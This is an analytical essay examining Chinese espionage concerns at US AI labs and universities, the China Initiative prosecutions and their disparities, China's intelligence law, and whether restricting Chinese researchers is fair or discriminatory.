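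The department liked to cite two statistics: about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state, and about 60 per cent of trade secret cases had some link to China. The first figure covers few people, since Kim found that prosecutors charged only 31 of 276 defendants with economic espionage between 1996 and 2020. Both figures also depend on which suspects the department chose to investigate and charge, so they can't show that those choices were sound.

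Prosecutors can also pursue theft for Chinese companies without a programme named after China. They charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding two years after the China Initiative ended.

### Whether prosecutors treated defendants equally

Andrew Kim, a lawyer, has published two studies of prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act. The first, which appeared as a summary in 2017 and a law review article in 2018, used a random sample of 136 cases with 187 defendants. The second, produced with the Committee of 100 in 2021, covered every case Kim could find from 1996 to 2020, which came to 190 cases and 276 defendants. The share of defendants with Chinese names rose from 16 per cent before 2009 to more than half afterwards. The second study also found large differences in what happened to them:

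| | Western names | Chinese names |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 137 | 104 |
| Never convicted, or convicted only of false statements or similar offences | 11% | 25% |
| Average sentence | 12 months | 27 months |
| Summoned to court instead of arrested | 62% | 22% |
| Refused bail | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| Charges announced in a press release | 51% | 83% |

The first study found similar gaps in convictions and sentences, but it only weakly confirms these results because the two studies must share many cases. Some of the percentages are also based on very few people. Given the size of the groups, judges could have refused bail to at most about eight defendants with Chinese names and two with Western names.

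Court records rarely state a defendant's ethnicity, so Kim inferred it from full names. Several people checked each name and searched Google and Facebook when a name, such as Lee or Park, could have more than one origin. The "Western" group included Hispanic and Eastern European names. This method misclassifies some people who changed their names through marriage or adoption.

A name also doesn't reveal citizenship. Kim's second study presumed that defendants were Americans unless the indictment or a press release said otherwise. On that basis, 51 per cent of the defendants of Chinese descent were US citizens. *Red Scare?* (Fang and Li, 2021) used more of the court documents from a larger set of cases and identified only 36 per cent of Chinese-named defendants as citizens. Kim probably counted some foreign nationals as Chinese Americans, which weakens the study's most quoted claim, that as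 many as one in three Asian Americans charged under the law may have been falsely accused.

"Falsely accused" is also too strong, because prosecutors sometimes drop a case against a guilty person, for example when a judge has excluded important evidence. Kim acknowledges this, and also acknowledges that the people with longer sentences may have stolen more valuable secrets.

Lewis, a law professor who commented on the 2021 study, gives several possible reasons for the disparities. Prosecutors may be biased, perhaps without knowing it. People of Chinese nationality or descent may commit a larger share of these crimes. Or the FBI may find more suspects of Chinese descent because it spends more time looking for them. These explanations can all be partly true. The department says it investigates people for what they do, not who they are, and Lewis agrees that unequal results alone do not prove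 intent to discriminate.

Information about investigations would help most. David Harris, a law professor who reviewed Kim's first study, pointed out that nobody outside the government knows how many people of each background the FBI investigated, or how many of those investigations led to charges. If agents investigated far more people of Chinese descent and cleared a much larger share of them than of other people, that would suggest agents began those investigations with weaker grounds for suspicion.

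The economists Fang and Li reasoned that if people of Chinese descent really did steal more often, prosecutors would charge more of them, but the charges would succeed as often as charges against anyone else. If prosecutors were prejudiced, they would charge Chinese defendants on weaker evidence and lose more of those cases. Of the 99 defendants with Chinese names whose cases had closed, 30 (30 per cent) were acquitted or had their charges dismissed, compared with 39 of 215 other defendants (18 per cent).

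They found a similar gap between Chinese Americans and other US citizens, and no significant difference in case outcomes between Chinese Americans and Chinese nationals. This counts against one innocent explanation for the gap, that prosecutors file charges early because a foreign suspect might flee the country.

Unequal failure rates can still arise without bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prosecutors charge anyone they have at least a 70 per cent chance of convicting. The evidence gives them an 80 per cent chance against half of the Western defendants and a 98 per cent chance against the other half, so 11 per cent of those cases fail. The cases against Chinese defendants depend on witnesses in China and each have a 75 per cent chance of conviction, so 25 per cent fail. Prosecutors have applied the same standard to everyone, yet the results match the 11 and 25 per cent that Kim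 found.

Fang and Li address this problem with a model in which thieves and prosecutors react to each other. A prosecutor gains 1 from each conviction and loses *t*, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the defendant's group, from each charge. Prosecutors therefore gain by charging people whose chance of guilt is above *t*. Potential thieves in the group steal less when charges become more likely and more when charges become less likely. At equilibrium, the chance of guilt equals *t* for everyone in the group, so there is no difference between strong and borderline cases. A lower conviction rate for Chinese defendants then means that prosecutors act as if they lose less by charging them, which Fang and Li interpret as prejudice.

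The model assumes that potential thieves know a lot about how prosecutors choose cases. Fang and Li therefore also looked at borderline cases, such as those in which one defendant was guilty and another went free, and found a similar gap. But they picked these cases by their outcomes, so the comparison is a poor check on how strong the evidence was at the start.

Even if prosecutors did accept weaker evidence, they may have done so because of the country that stood to benefit rather than the defendant's ancestry. An official who thinks theft for China does unusual harm might pursue a weak case against anyone accused of it. Researchers could test this by comparing Chinese and Western defendants accused of helping China. Fang and Li's data include 183 such defendants, but only 17 had Western names, too few for a reliable comparison.

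The studies make it likely that prosecutors brought weaker cases against people with Chinese names than against others. They provide much less evidence about why. A case does an innocent defendant about the same harm whatever the reason.

### Fear, departures and lost research

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at US universities. They reported that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academics in the United States, a figure that combines 51 per cent who felt unsafe with 21 per cent who were unsure. Sixty-one per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent had considered not applying for more, and most of these said they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms.

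The results probably overstate the fear, as Xie and colleagues warn. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group formed in response to Chen's arrest, distributed the survey through its members and professional associations. The response rate is unknown, and people the programme had affected were more likely to answer. Engineers and computer scientists made up 35 per cent of the sample, compared with 18 per cent of a similar group in census data, and they were more fearful than mathematicians and physical scientists.

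Two other surveys, with different weaknesses, produced similar results. University of Michigan researchers invited 927 members of Asian and Chinese faculty associations at five universities and received 295 full responses (32 per cent). Of those respondents, 59 per cent did not feel safe. The University of Arizona and the Committee of 100 surveyed scientists at 83 universities. Only 6.8 per cent responded, but the survey included a comparison group. About 51 per cent of the 1,060 scientists with Chinese surnames feared surveillance by the US government, compared with 12 per cent of the 889 others, according to an article republished by the Committee of 100 (2021).

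Fear of the government did not always mean doubting the threat from China. Times Higher Education's *Ethnic Chinese scientists fear heavy US surveillance* reports that nearly three-quarters of the non-Chinese scientists in the Arizona survey wanted the United States to be tougher on China over stolen intellectual property, almost twice the rate among their Chinese colleagues. This implies that more than a third of the Chinese scientists wanted the same.

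The fear had causes besides the China Initiative. When Xie and colleagues asked why people felt unsafe, 67 per cent blamed government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65 per cent blamed anti-Asian hate and violence, which had become more prominent during the pandemic.

Annual departures of scientists of Chinese descent from the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, which summarises the 2023 version of a study by Xie and colleagues. By 2021, 67 per cent of those leaving went to mainland China or Hong Kong, up from 48 per cent. Xie and colleagues used surnames and the institutions listed on papers to find scientists who had begun their careers in the United States and later published only from elsewhere.

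It is harder to say how many left because of the programme. Stanford SCCEI reports that departures grew by 75 per cent after 2018. If that means from 2018 to 2021, annual growth rose from about 7 per cent to about 20 per cent. But the 2022 version of the study, which counts only moves to China, shows departures rising from 370 in 2010 to 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. On those figures, annual growth slowed slightly, from about 14 per cent to about 12 per cent. China was also attracting scientists with money, prestige and good jobs throughout the period.

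Song-Chun Zhu, who ran a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, was one of those who left. He now heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. An article that spread widely on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending such people back.

The best evidence on research output concerns the NIH inquiries. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. It measured how each group's output changed after 2018, so lasting differences between the groups would not affect the result. Scientists with collaborators in China published about 2 per cent fewer papers than expected, and citations to their work fell by about 10 per cent.

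The pandemic may explain part of the decline, since China's travel restrictions were unusually strict, but the decline began in 2019. Jia and colleagues estimate that 28.5 per cent of the scientists with Chinese collaborators were of Asian descent, and found that they suffered more than the others. The inquiries therefore also harmed many researchers who were not of Asian descent, because of whom they worked with.

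### Attempts to bring the programme back

In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 to advance a spending package that included instructions to restore the China Initiative's policies. Tom Cole, a Republican from Oklahoma, defended the instructions as necessary to stop Chinese technology theft. Lawmakers removed the instructions in January 2026, after 82 groups supported a letter opposing them.

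Some lawyers say the China Initiative has returned under another form. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, said in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He also said most of the investigations had not led to charges, according to NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*. Clay Zhu, a California lawyer, said the authorities now preferred civil enforcement, which attracts less attention. Such lawyers hear about investigations long before the public does, but their clients are not a representative sample.

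The publicly known prosecutions mostly involve junior researchers and biological samples. In June 2025 agents arrested Yunqing Jian, a Chinese researcher at the University of Michigan, over a wheat fungus that prosecutors called a potential weapon for agricultural terrorism. 聯合新聞網 reported that plant scientists responded that the strain was already widespread in the United States. Prosecutors also charged Chengxuan Han at Michigan and Youhuang Xiang at Indiana University over common laboratory materials with incorrect customs labels, and accused Xiang of concealing his Chinese Communist Party membership. The government deported all three after their convictions.

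Officials say strict enforcement protects American farming and national security. Michael German, a former FBI agent, thinks the government has turned routine customs violations into national security cases. The defendants in these cases were Chinese nationals on temporary visas, so the cases are not direct evidence of how the government treats Chinese Americans.

The dispute also involves Roger Innes, a biologist at Indiana who is not Chinese and ran the laboratory where Xiang worked. Innes had written in expert testimony that the fungus posed no security threat. In May 2026, officers who did not identify themselves sealed his laboratory, and Innes accused the government of warning academics not to speak up for Chinese researchers. The university at first said the Agriculture Department had asked for the closure, but the department denied it.

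## Is it racist to raise the threat?

Whether a warning about Chinese espionage is racist depends on what it claims. Such warnings can contain four different claims, and speakers often move from one to another without saying so:

- The Chinese state spies on American AI labs.
- Chinese nationals face pressure from that state that other people do not.
- Employers should trust Chinese nationals less than their colleagues.
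- Employers should trust people of Chinese descent less than their colleagues.

Saying that the Chinese state spies is a claim about a government, so it isn't racist even if it's wrong. The Chinese government does pressure some Chinese nationals, and saying so is also a claim about what a government does. But the evidence doesn't support distrusting Chinese nationals in general, and distrusting people because of their ancestry is racial discrimination.

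### Claims about the Chinese state

There is good evidence that China-linked hackers have targeted staff at American labs, but no public evidence that they have taken a frontier model's weights. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee in June 2026 that China was still running an "epic campaign" of industrial espionage, according to The Tribune's *Alarm bell for US*.

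Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo at OpenAI made a claim of this kind, if he has described it accurately. Zvi Mowshowitz called it "totally absurd" for the company's HR department to call the worry racist. Mowshowitz acknowledged that he had heard only one side, but he is right if Aschenbrenner's account is accurate.

Some leading Asian American organisations accept that the threat is real. John C. Yang, who heads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, testified at the same hearing as Shedd. A congressman asked him whether the government could go after Chinese Communist Party infiltration of university research without treating Chinese Americans as suspects. "I think there is a way," Yang replied, and recommended stronger conflict-of-interest disclosure rules, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question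 Witnesses*. In its summary, *Testimony of John C. Yang For Hearing of the Select Committee* (2026), his organisation asks Congress for precise, evidence-based enforcement and objects to policies that confuse Asian Americans and immigrants with foreign governments.

An accusation against China's government can still hurt people of Chinese descent. In July 2026 President Trump repeated unsubstantiated claims in a speech that Beijing was interfering in US elections. *Asian-American groups fear Trump’s escalating rhetoric will fuel racism in US* (Magnier, 2026) quotes Joanna Yang Qing Derman of Asian Americans Advancing Justice, who called the speech "an extension of racism and xenophobic behaviour". Community leaders feared that it would lead to more hate crimes. They had reason to worry, since a survey cited by NextShark found that one in five US adults already believed Chinese Americans posed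 a threat to society.

The risk that bigots will misuse an accusation against Beijing is a reason to check it carefully before making it and to say plainly that it concerns a government, but not a reason to call every such accusation racist. Bigots can misuse an accurate report on Chinese hacking as easily as a false one, so a rule against saying anything they might misuse would also forbid true warnings.

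Some critics object to who is giving the warning. *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, a newsletter post from Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, criticizes a news story on covert operations tied to China whose only sources were OpenAI's reports and one of its employees. The post argues that the story let OpenAI present itself as the good guy. Relying on one company with a stake in the story is a weakness, but it would be the same weakness in a story about Russia, and it does not show that anyone involved was prejudiced.

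### Pressure on Chinese nationals

People who say that Chinese nationals are a special risk usually start with the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires any organisation or citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand such help, and Article 10 lets them operate abroad. Carlsson's briefing for the Swedish National China Centre, *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), concludes that the duty also covers Chinese citizens living abroad.

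The law is less clear about what a citizen must do. Article 11 directs the agencies to collect information about foreign-backed activity that endangers China's security or interests, which does not obviously include an American company's training methods. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law, doubts that Article 7 was meant to make citizens gather information, though he thinks they would struggle to refuse a direct request. But Murray Scot Tanner, an American defence analyst, argued in Lawfare that the law's concept of national security could cover virtually any issue, including technology.

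The penalties are vague too. Article 28 allows up to 15 days' detention for obstructing intelligence work, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. It does not mention people who decline to help, but Tanner's *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law* (WITA) points out that the law never defines obstruction or distinguishes it from a failure to cooperate.

Carlsson thinks the law made little practical difference to Chinese citizens, because it confirmed what the agencies were already doing. In her view, citizens find it hard to refuse the agencies because the party-state controls the legal system. If so, both sides make too much of Article 7. Quoting it does not show that any engineer has received a demand, and a narrow reading of it would not protect an engineer who did receive one.

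Commentators also describe China's intelligence law as covering people it does not mention. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says the law made cooperation a requirement "for all Chinese everywhere". Article 7 refers to citizens, so Chinese ancestry alone does not make someone subject to it.

Threats against relatives are a better reason for concern. Matthew Turpin, a former China director at the National Security Council, described them in *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford*, a May 2025 investigation by The Stanford Review, a student newspaper. He said Chinese authorities had called in parents and other relatives for "a talk with the police" to encourage people abroad to hand over information. The article gives no names or dates for these cases.

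Funding can also give the Chinese state leverage over students. The China Scholarship Council, a state body, funds an estimated 15 per cent of Chinese students at American universities. Experts told the Review that recipients have to report regularly to Chinese diplomats about their research. The Review also cites a Radio Free Asia report that some recipients had to sign loyalty pledges backed by guarantors, often relatives, who would have to pay if the student broke the pledge.

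The public record is stronger on pressure against dissidents. A Hong Kong court sentenced the father of Anna Kwok, a democracy activist based in the United States, to eight months in prison for a national security offence. A congressional report cites the case as an example of Chinese coercion, according to California Insider's *China Uses Fear and Coercion for Transnational Repression, Congressional Report Says*. If the report is right, the authorities will punish a relative in China to put pressure on somebody in America. But they wanted to silence Kwok, and there is no comparable public case of them threatening a family to get secrets from a frontier lab.

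Such cases may exist without becoming public, since the people involved have good reason to keep quiet. A lab could reasonably assume that some of its employees could face this kind of pressure, but not that they all do, or that everyone who does gives in. The Review says that Chinese law leaves students "no option" but to comply, yet its own expert says some resist by handing over the bare minimum.

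Citizenship is only a rough guide to who is vulnerable to foreign pressure. Carlsson points out that someone with family or property in China may be vulnerable whatever passport they hold. An American engineer whose parents live in Shanghai may be easier to pressure than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California. Other governments also threaten people's relatives, so an Iranian or Russian employee could be in the same position.

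The people under pressure are its victims, as the Review says of Chinese students. A researcher whose mother the police have visited has done nothing wrong and may despise the officials responsible. She is also best placed to warn her employer. If she expects to lose her job for reporting the threat, she will probably keep it secret, which makes her easier to blackmail.

### Distrusting Chinese nationals

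Some politicians think the pressure justifies excluding all Chinese citizens from sensitive work. In January 2026, eleven senators urged the energy secretary to bar them from America's national laboratories. The senators argued that Chinese law and intimidation abroad made it impossible to vet people adequately, according to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* (2026).

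The senators' argument doesn't depend on anyone's ancestry or assume that most Chinese scientists are disloyal. Governments also lawfully treat citizens and foreigners differently in many ways. But a ban on Chinese citizens treats each of them as though they had already given in to the pressure. The Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights group, made this objection when the Trump administration announced plans to revoke Chinese students' visas. Its *Trump’s New Assault on Chinese Students and Scholars Betrays Americans’ Core Values* says the policy targeted people for their nationality "rather than any individual actions".

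The fewer spies there are, the more unfair general distrust would be. Even if Jacob Coxon's 90 per cent estimate is right, almost everyone at the labs could be honest. If a hypothetical lab had 3,000 employees, each with the same independent chance of being a spy, a chance of about 1 in 1,300 would be enough to make the probability of at least one spy 90 per cent. The expected number of spies would be between two and three, and each employee would be 99.9 per cent likely to be innocent.

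The result changes less than one might expect if Chinese nationals are a higher risk. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 employees are Chinese nationals and each is five times as likely as a colleague to be a spy. If the overall probability stays at 90 per cent, about 1 in 470 Chinese nationals would be a spy, compared with about 1 in 2,300 other employees. Each Chinese national would still be 99.8 per cent likely to be innocent. Because there are four times as many other employees, they would account for about 44 per cent of the expected spies, and a security team that watched only Chinese nationals would miss them.

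Screening people individually is fairer than distrusting them all, but it still produces many false alarms when spies are rare. Suppose 5 of 2,000 Chinese nationals at American labs are agents, and a screen catches 80 per cent of agents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 4 agents and about 100 innocent people. If the labs dismissed everyone flagged, they would lose about 100 innocent researchers and still employ one agent.

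The screen would have some use, because someone it flagged would be about 15 times as likely to be an agent as the average person in the group. That could justify a discreet second look. If a second check was just as accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would leave about eight people, three of them agents, for investigators to look at closely. The harm to innocent people depends largely on what happens after they are flagged, and a confidential review does much less damage than a dismissal or an arrest.

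Conduct is far better evidence of spying than birthplace is. Very few innocent people secretly upload confidential files, conceal outside jobs and have a colleague scan their badge, as Linwei Ding did. Google could have looked for each of these signs without knowing where anyone was born.

A company that asks an engineer about an undisclosed job in Shanghai is asking about conduct. Asking all staff whether a foreign government could put pressure on their families concerns their circumstances, and is fair if the company keeps the answers confidential and offers help. A company that refuses an engineer a promotion because of a Chinese passport is judging them by citizenship, which most people acquire at birth, and one that reads an engineer's messages because their surname is Li is judging them by ancestry.

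People in an office can easily lose sight of these distinctions, because they know their colleagues' faces and surnames but seldom know their citizenship. Even if a company restricted only Chinese citizens, staff might start to suspect an American called Li or a colleague from Singapore. A company that thinks it needs such a restriction therefore has to consider how the restriction would affect people it does not cover.

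### Distrusting people of Chinese descent

Eileen Wang, the former mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty in 2026 to acting as an illegal agent of the Chinese government. Prosecutors said Wang took orders from Chinese officials over WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and posted their propaganda on a sham news site, according to Splice Today's *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question* (2026). A case like Wang's is almost no evidence about millions of other Chinese Americans, so it doesn't justify distrust based on ancestry.

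A stronger argument is that the Chinese government cares about ancestry. Carlsson writes that China's leaders define who is Chinese partly by ethnicity and bloodline, potentially over several generations, so people of Chinese origin abroad are at greater risk of surveillance and pressure. She gives the example of Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who Chinese authorities claim has taken back his Chinese citizenship.

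This suggests that Chinese intelligence officers may approach Chinese Americans more often than other Americans, but it doesn't show that Chinese Americans are more likely to agree to help. A company can respond by telling all staff how these approaches work and making them easy to report. If it trusted Chinese Americans less, it would be acting on Beijing's idea that ancestry determines loyalty, and punishing people because a foreign government targets them.

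The Splice Today article shows how a warning about espionage can turn into a complaint about where engineers were born. It begins with Wang's case and says that not every Chinese-born engineer is a spy. It also says that the industry's "talent ledger reads like a Beijing alumni newsletter". Some of its proposals are sensible and would apply to everyone, such as thorough background checks and tighter limits on access to model weights. But it also calls for putting "more American-born talent" in charge.

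That last proposal has little to do with spying for China. It would do nothing to stop US-born spies, and it would count against immigrants from India or France and US citizens born abroad, such as Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

Yang told the June hearing that "broad, ethnicity-based suspicion" had too often replaced enforcement based on evidence. According to Legis1, he listed the Chinese Exclusion Act, the imprisonment of Japanese Americans and the China Initiative as periods when tension with China led the country to treat Asian Americans as suspects. The imprisonment of Japanese Americans did not stem from tension with China, which was a US ally in the war against Japan, but it is still a clear example of a government responding to another country's actions by punishing its own citizens for their ancestry.

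### The order and wording of a warning

In June 2026 the AI researcher Susan Zhang argued that talk of coercion risk hides "sinophobia" and that the wording and order of such warnings matter. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replied that basic security should come first and that discrimination would backfire.

Zhang's suspicion is reasonable in some cases. A manager who wants fewer Chinese colleagues can say that he trusts them and worries only about their government. That sounds kinder than an accusation of disloyalty, but if he then takes them off every important project, the result for them is the same. One test of his sincerity is whether he has the same worry about employees with family in Russia or the Gulf, and whether he offers to help anyone under threat.

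The order in which a company adopts security measures can also suggest whether prejudice is involved. Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly at or just below the level of security needed to stop industrial spies. A company in that position has a lot to fix, such as how many people can copy its model weights, before it considers anyone's nationality. If it started with nationality, its staff could fairly ask why.

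But coercion is a real problem, and treating every mention of it as disguised prejudice would leave its victims without help. Zhang's argument is best read as a call for precise wording. Writing "the Ministry of State Security may threaten employees' families" identifies who is responsible, while "our Chinese staff are a coercion risk" makes the victims sound like the danger.

The basic security that Brundage advises hinders spies of every nationality. Discrimination could drive good researchers to a competitor or to China, discourage those who stay from reporting suspicious approaches, and help Chinese recruiters persuade them that America will never trust them. But even good network security cannot stop a researcher with legitimate access to a valuable method from passing it on, so a company that has done the basics still has to decide how to protect people who might come under pressure.

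Anthropic has lost at least one researcher over how it described China. When the company stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies abroad in September 2025, it called China an "adversarial nation". Yao Shunyu, a physicist who helped develop Claude 3.7 Sonnet, left that month for Google DeepMind, according to Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026).

In his departure post, Yao attributed about 40 per cent of his decision to what he called Anthropic's "anti-china statements". He thought most people at the company would disagree with the phrase "adversarial nation", but he did not see how he could stay. He also called Anthropic one of the best places for physicists to begin AI research.

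Yao complained that the company's statements were hostile to China, which is different from calling them racist. Anthropic could reply that it was describing relations between states and that the Chinese government does act as a rival. But "nation" can mean a people as well as a state, and a Chinese employee could easily feel that the word included them. Saying "the Chinese government" would have made the same point with less risk of misunderstanding. Yao might have left anyway, since he may have objected to the policy as well as the phrase, and more than half of his decision had nothing to do with either.

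In late 2026, Will DePue, who had worked on OpenAI's Sora video model, made a more serious allegation. He said on a podcast that Anthropic did not like hiring Chinese people and that OpenAI had considerably more Chinese staff. VietTimes' *Cựu kỹ sư OpenAI cáo buộc Anthropic* reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The article also cites a Chinese report that several graduates of a university in Wuhan had joined Anthropic that year.

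Those hires are evidence against a complete bar on people from China, but Anthropic could still be rejecting a larger share of Chinese applicants than of equally qualified applicants from elsewhere. Comparing the number of Chinese staff at each company would not settle this, because Yao's reasons for leaving suggest that fewer Chinese researchers may want to work at Anthropic. The best evidence would be offer rates for applicants with similar qualifications. DePue worked for a rival and was less likely to know those rates than Anthropic's own recruiters. If he is right, Anthropic has gone beyond warning about a government and is treating job applicants unfairly.

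### Whether fear of the label silences warnings

Someone who expects to be called a racist for reporting a security problem may not report it. Nobody can count the warnings people withheld, so the many public warnings about China do not prove that the label has no effect.

The OpenAI case is the best-known example, but it is only limited evidence of silencing. Aschenbrenner's official warning was for sending his memo to the board, so managers may have cared more about his bypassing them than about China. The HR person's remark did not silence him, since he told Patel that he had raised security concerns repeatedly. But it may have discouraged colleagues who heard about it and were less willing to argue.

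The Stanford Review argues more directly that accusations of racism protect spies. Its reporters interviewed more than a dozen people, most anonymously, and described a "culture of silence" at Stanford. One anonymous China expert said that many professors and administrators had used claims of racial profiling to block action. The Republican politician Michelle Steel told the newspaper that such claims were a deliberate effort to hide Beijing's harassment of its own citizens.

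The interviews are evidence that some people at Stanford are afraid to talk, but their fear has several causes. The Review says its sources feared retaliation from the Chinese Communist Party as well as from other academics. A student who had experienced espionage would not describe it even in an encrypted message because "the risk is too high". Fear of the Chinese state would explain that better than fear of being called a racist. The Review also attributes the silence partly to $64 million in Chinese funding.

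Its examples do not fully support its conclusion that there are Chinese spies at Stanford. The main one is "Charles Chen", who contacted students through social media, offered one a trip to Beijing and seemed to know things about her she had never told him. Experts thought he was probably working for Chinese intelligence. But he was an outsider using a false profile, so keeping Chinese students out of Stanford would not have stopped him.

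The other named example is Chen Song, a visiting researcher whom prosecutors accused in 2020 of hiding her ties to the Chinese military. They charged her with lying, not espionage, and dropped the case in July 2021. The Review does not mention that the case was dropped. An investigation that relies so heavily on anonymous sources should be especially careful with the facts readers can check.

The Review also criticises the Asian American Scholar Forum (AASF) for condemning espionage investigations in terms that "can hardly be distinguished" from those of China Daily, a state-run newspaper. Chinese state media do take up complaints of bias, as in China Daily's *Geopolitical tensions fuel bias concerns* (2026). Beijing gains when Americans see its critics as racists, whether or not the complaints are true, so its interest in a complaint is not evidence that the complaint is false. AASF says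 it wants clear rules and due process, which are worth having regardless of China Daily's position.

By late 2026, fear of being called racist was not preventing public warnings about the Chinese state. US agencies had named six Chinese companies, members of Congress were holding hearings, and leading labs were briefing their staff about spies. The fear probably has more effect inside a workplace, where the person raising a concern works with colleagues who might take it personally. To measure the effect, a lab could anonymously survey employees about whether they had kept a security concern to themselves and why. In the same survey, it could ask Chinese employees whether they would feel safe reporting a threat against their families.

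Managers who misuse the word "racist" also make real discrimination harder to challenge. Staff who have heard it applied to a memo about foreign hackers may take it less seriously when someone uses it to object to a proposed list of colleagues with Chinese surnames.

### Tests for a fair warning

A warning about espionage is fair only if it applies the same standard to every state. Aschenbrenner does well on this test, because he also asked OpenAI's leaders whether they should build essential AI infrastructure with authoritarian governments, and he told Patel that he worried about a Middle Eastern dictator controlling it. The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, tests whether other people are as consistent. His lawyer told The National (2026) that "where someone was born is not evidence of anything". Birthplace may affect which government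 could pressure a person, but it is not evidence of who hid a recorder. OpenAI's security footage would be just as relevant if the engineer in it were Chinese or American.

A fair warning about espionage also focuses on what people have done. Secret payments, unexplained downloads and hidden jobs are reasons to investigate anyone. Having family abroad may be a reason to offer an employee advice and protection, but it is not misconduct, and ancestry should not be considered at all.

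The person giving the warning should state the evidence and how strong it is. Coxon rejected stereotypes and named nobody, but he gave his listeners no way to check his estimate. Officials who must keep their sources secret can still say whether they are describing a confirmed theft, an attempt or a suspicion, and whether they mean a government, a company or one employee.

Finally, the remedy should be proportionate to the threat and likely to reduce it. Suppose someone writes a memo warning that Chinese state hackers could steal a lab's weights, describing earlier attacks and asking the lab to let fewer people copy them. The memo passes all of these tests, whoever wrote it. If the writer instead asked for extra monitoring of everyone with a Chinese surname, that request would be racist, however good the evidence about the hackers.

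## Vetting or excluding foreign researchers

Rules on foreign researchers could affect a large share of the people who build frontier models, but nobody outside the labs knows how large, because they don't publish the nationalities of their staff. The best available figures describe prominent researchers, many of whom work at universities.

### Who the rules would affect

CSET listed the 100 most published AI researchers in the United States between 2010 and 2021, the 100 most cited, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a score that combines output and citations. The lists overlapped, so they contained 217 people in total. About 70 per cent were foreign-born or foreign-educated, including 50 from China, 14 from India and 10 from the United Kingdom.

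Most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired, and about three-quarters held university posts while they published this work. Frontier labs also employ many younger engineers who publish little, so the share of foreigners at the labs could be higher or lower. The 70 per cent also includes naturalised Americans, whom a rule against Chinese nationals would not cover.

The other common figure, 38 per cent, comes from MacroPolo, a think tank that belonged to the Paulson Institute. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a random sample of 186 papers from the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers had 867 authors, and MacroPolo assigned each author to the country of their first degree. Among those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had first degrees from China and 37 per cent from the United States, according to VnExpress' *How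 Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. The one-point gap means little, since the margin of error was 7 points for the whole sample and larger for subgroups.

The Paulson Institute's *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World's Best and Brightest* (2024) confirms this reading, because it puts the two groups together at 75 per cent of top researchers at American institutions. It also puts China's share of top researchers worldwide at 47 per cent, up from 29 per cent in 2019.

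Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* instead describes the 38 per cent as the share of all authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences, and adds that 72 per cent of researchers educated in China now work in the United States. Both claims appear on a web page called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which is presented as version 3.0 of MacroPolo's study. But MacroPolo had announced that it was closing and would publish nothing new on its site. The page also says that only 16 per cent of top researchers educated in China worked there in 2019, while the original data put the figure at 37 per cent. The 72 per cent figure is therefore not safe to use.

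The country where a researcher earned their first degree is only a rough guide to nationality. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's Sora. Wang grew up in China but earned his first degree at Berkeley, so MacroPolo's method would count him as American.

Most Chinese AI researchers who reach the United States stay. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had first degrees from Chinese universities and worked at American institutions. Eighty-seven were still in the United States, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had moved to other countries. Because the sample is small, the true share moving to China could be anywhere from about 6 to 17 per cent. An older study by CSET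 found that 91 per cent of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years later.

These studies follow people who had already come to the United States, but Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that fewer are now coming. Between 2019 and 2022, Chinese institutions' share of top NeurIPS authors rose from 11 to 28 per cent, while American institutions' share fell from 59 to 42 per cent.

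### A ban on Chinese nationals

The broadest proposal is to exclude all Chinese nationals. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton and ten other Republican senators asked the energy secretary, Chris Wright, to deny them access to any site, information or technology at the national laboratories. The Energy Department oversees these 17 research centres, which are separate from the frontier labs and whose work includes nuclear weapons and AI. The senators were worried about the Genesis Mission, a government AI programme that The Washington Times (2026) likens to the Manhattan Project.

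According to the senators, the laboratories had approved access for as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals in recent years, not counting permanent residents. They argued that such numbers could overwhelm the department's counter-intelligence staff, and that vetting could not reveal ties to a Communist Party with 98 million members. They described the risk that Beijing could compel scientists to hand over what they had learned, but they also referred to Chinese nationals "who will turn everything they know over to the CCP". No public evidence supports that prediction about thousands of individuals.

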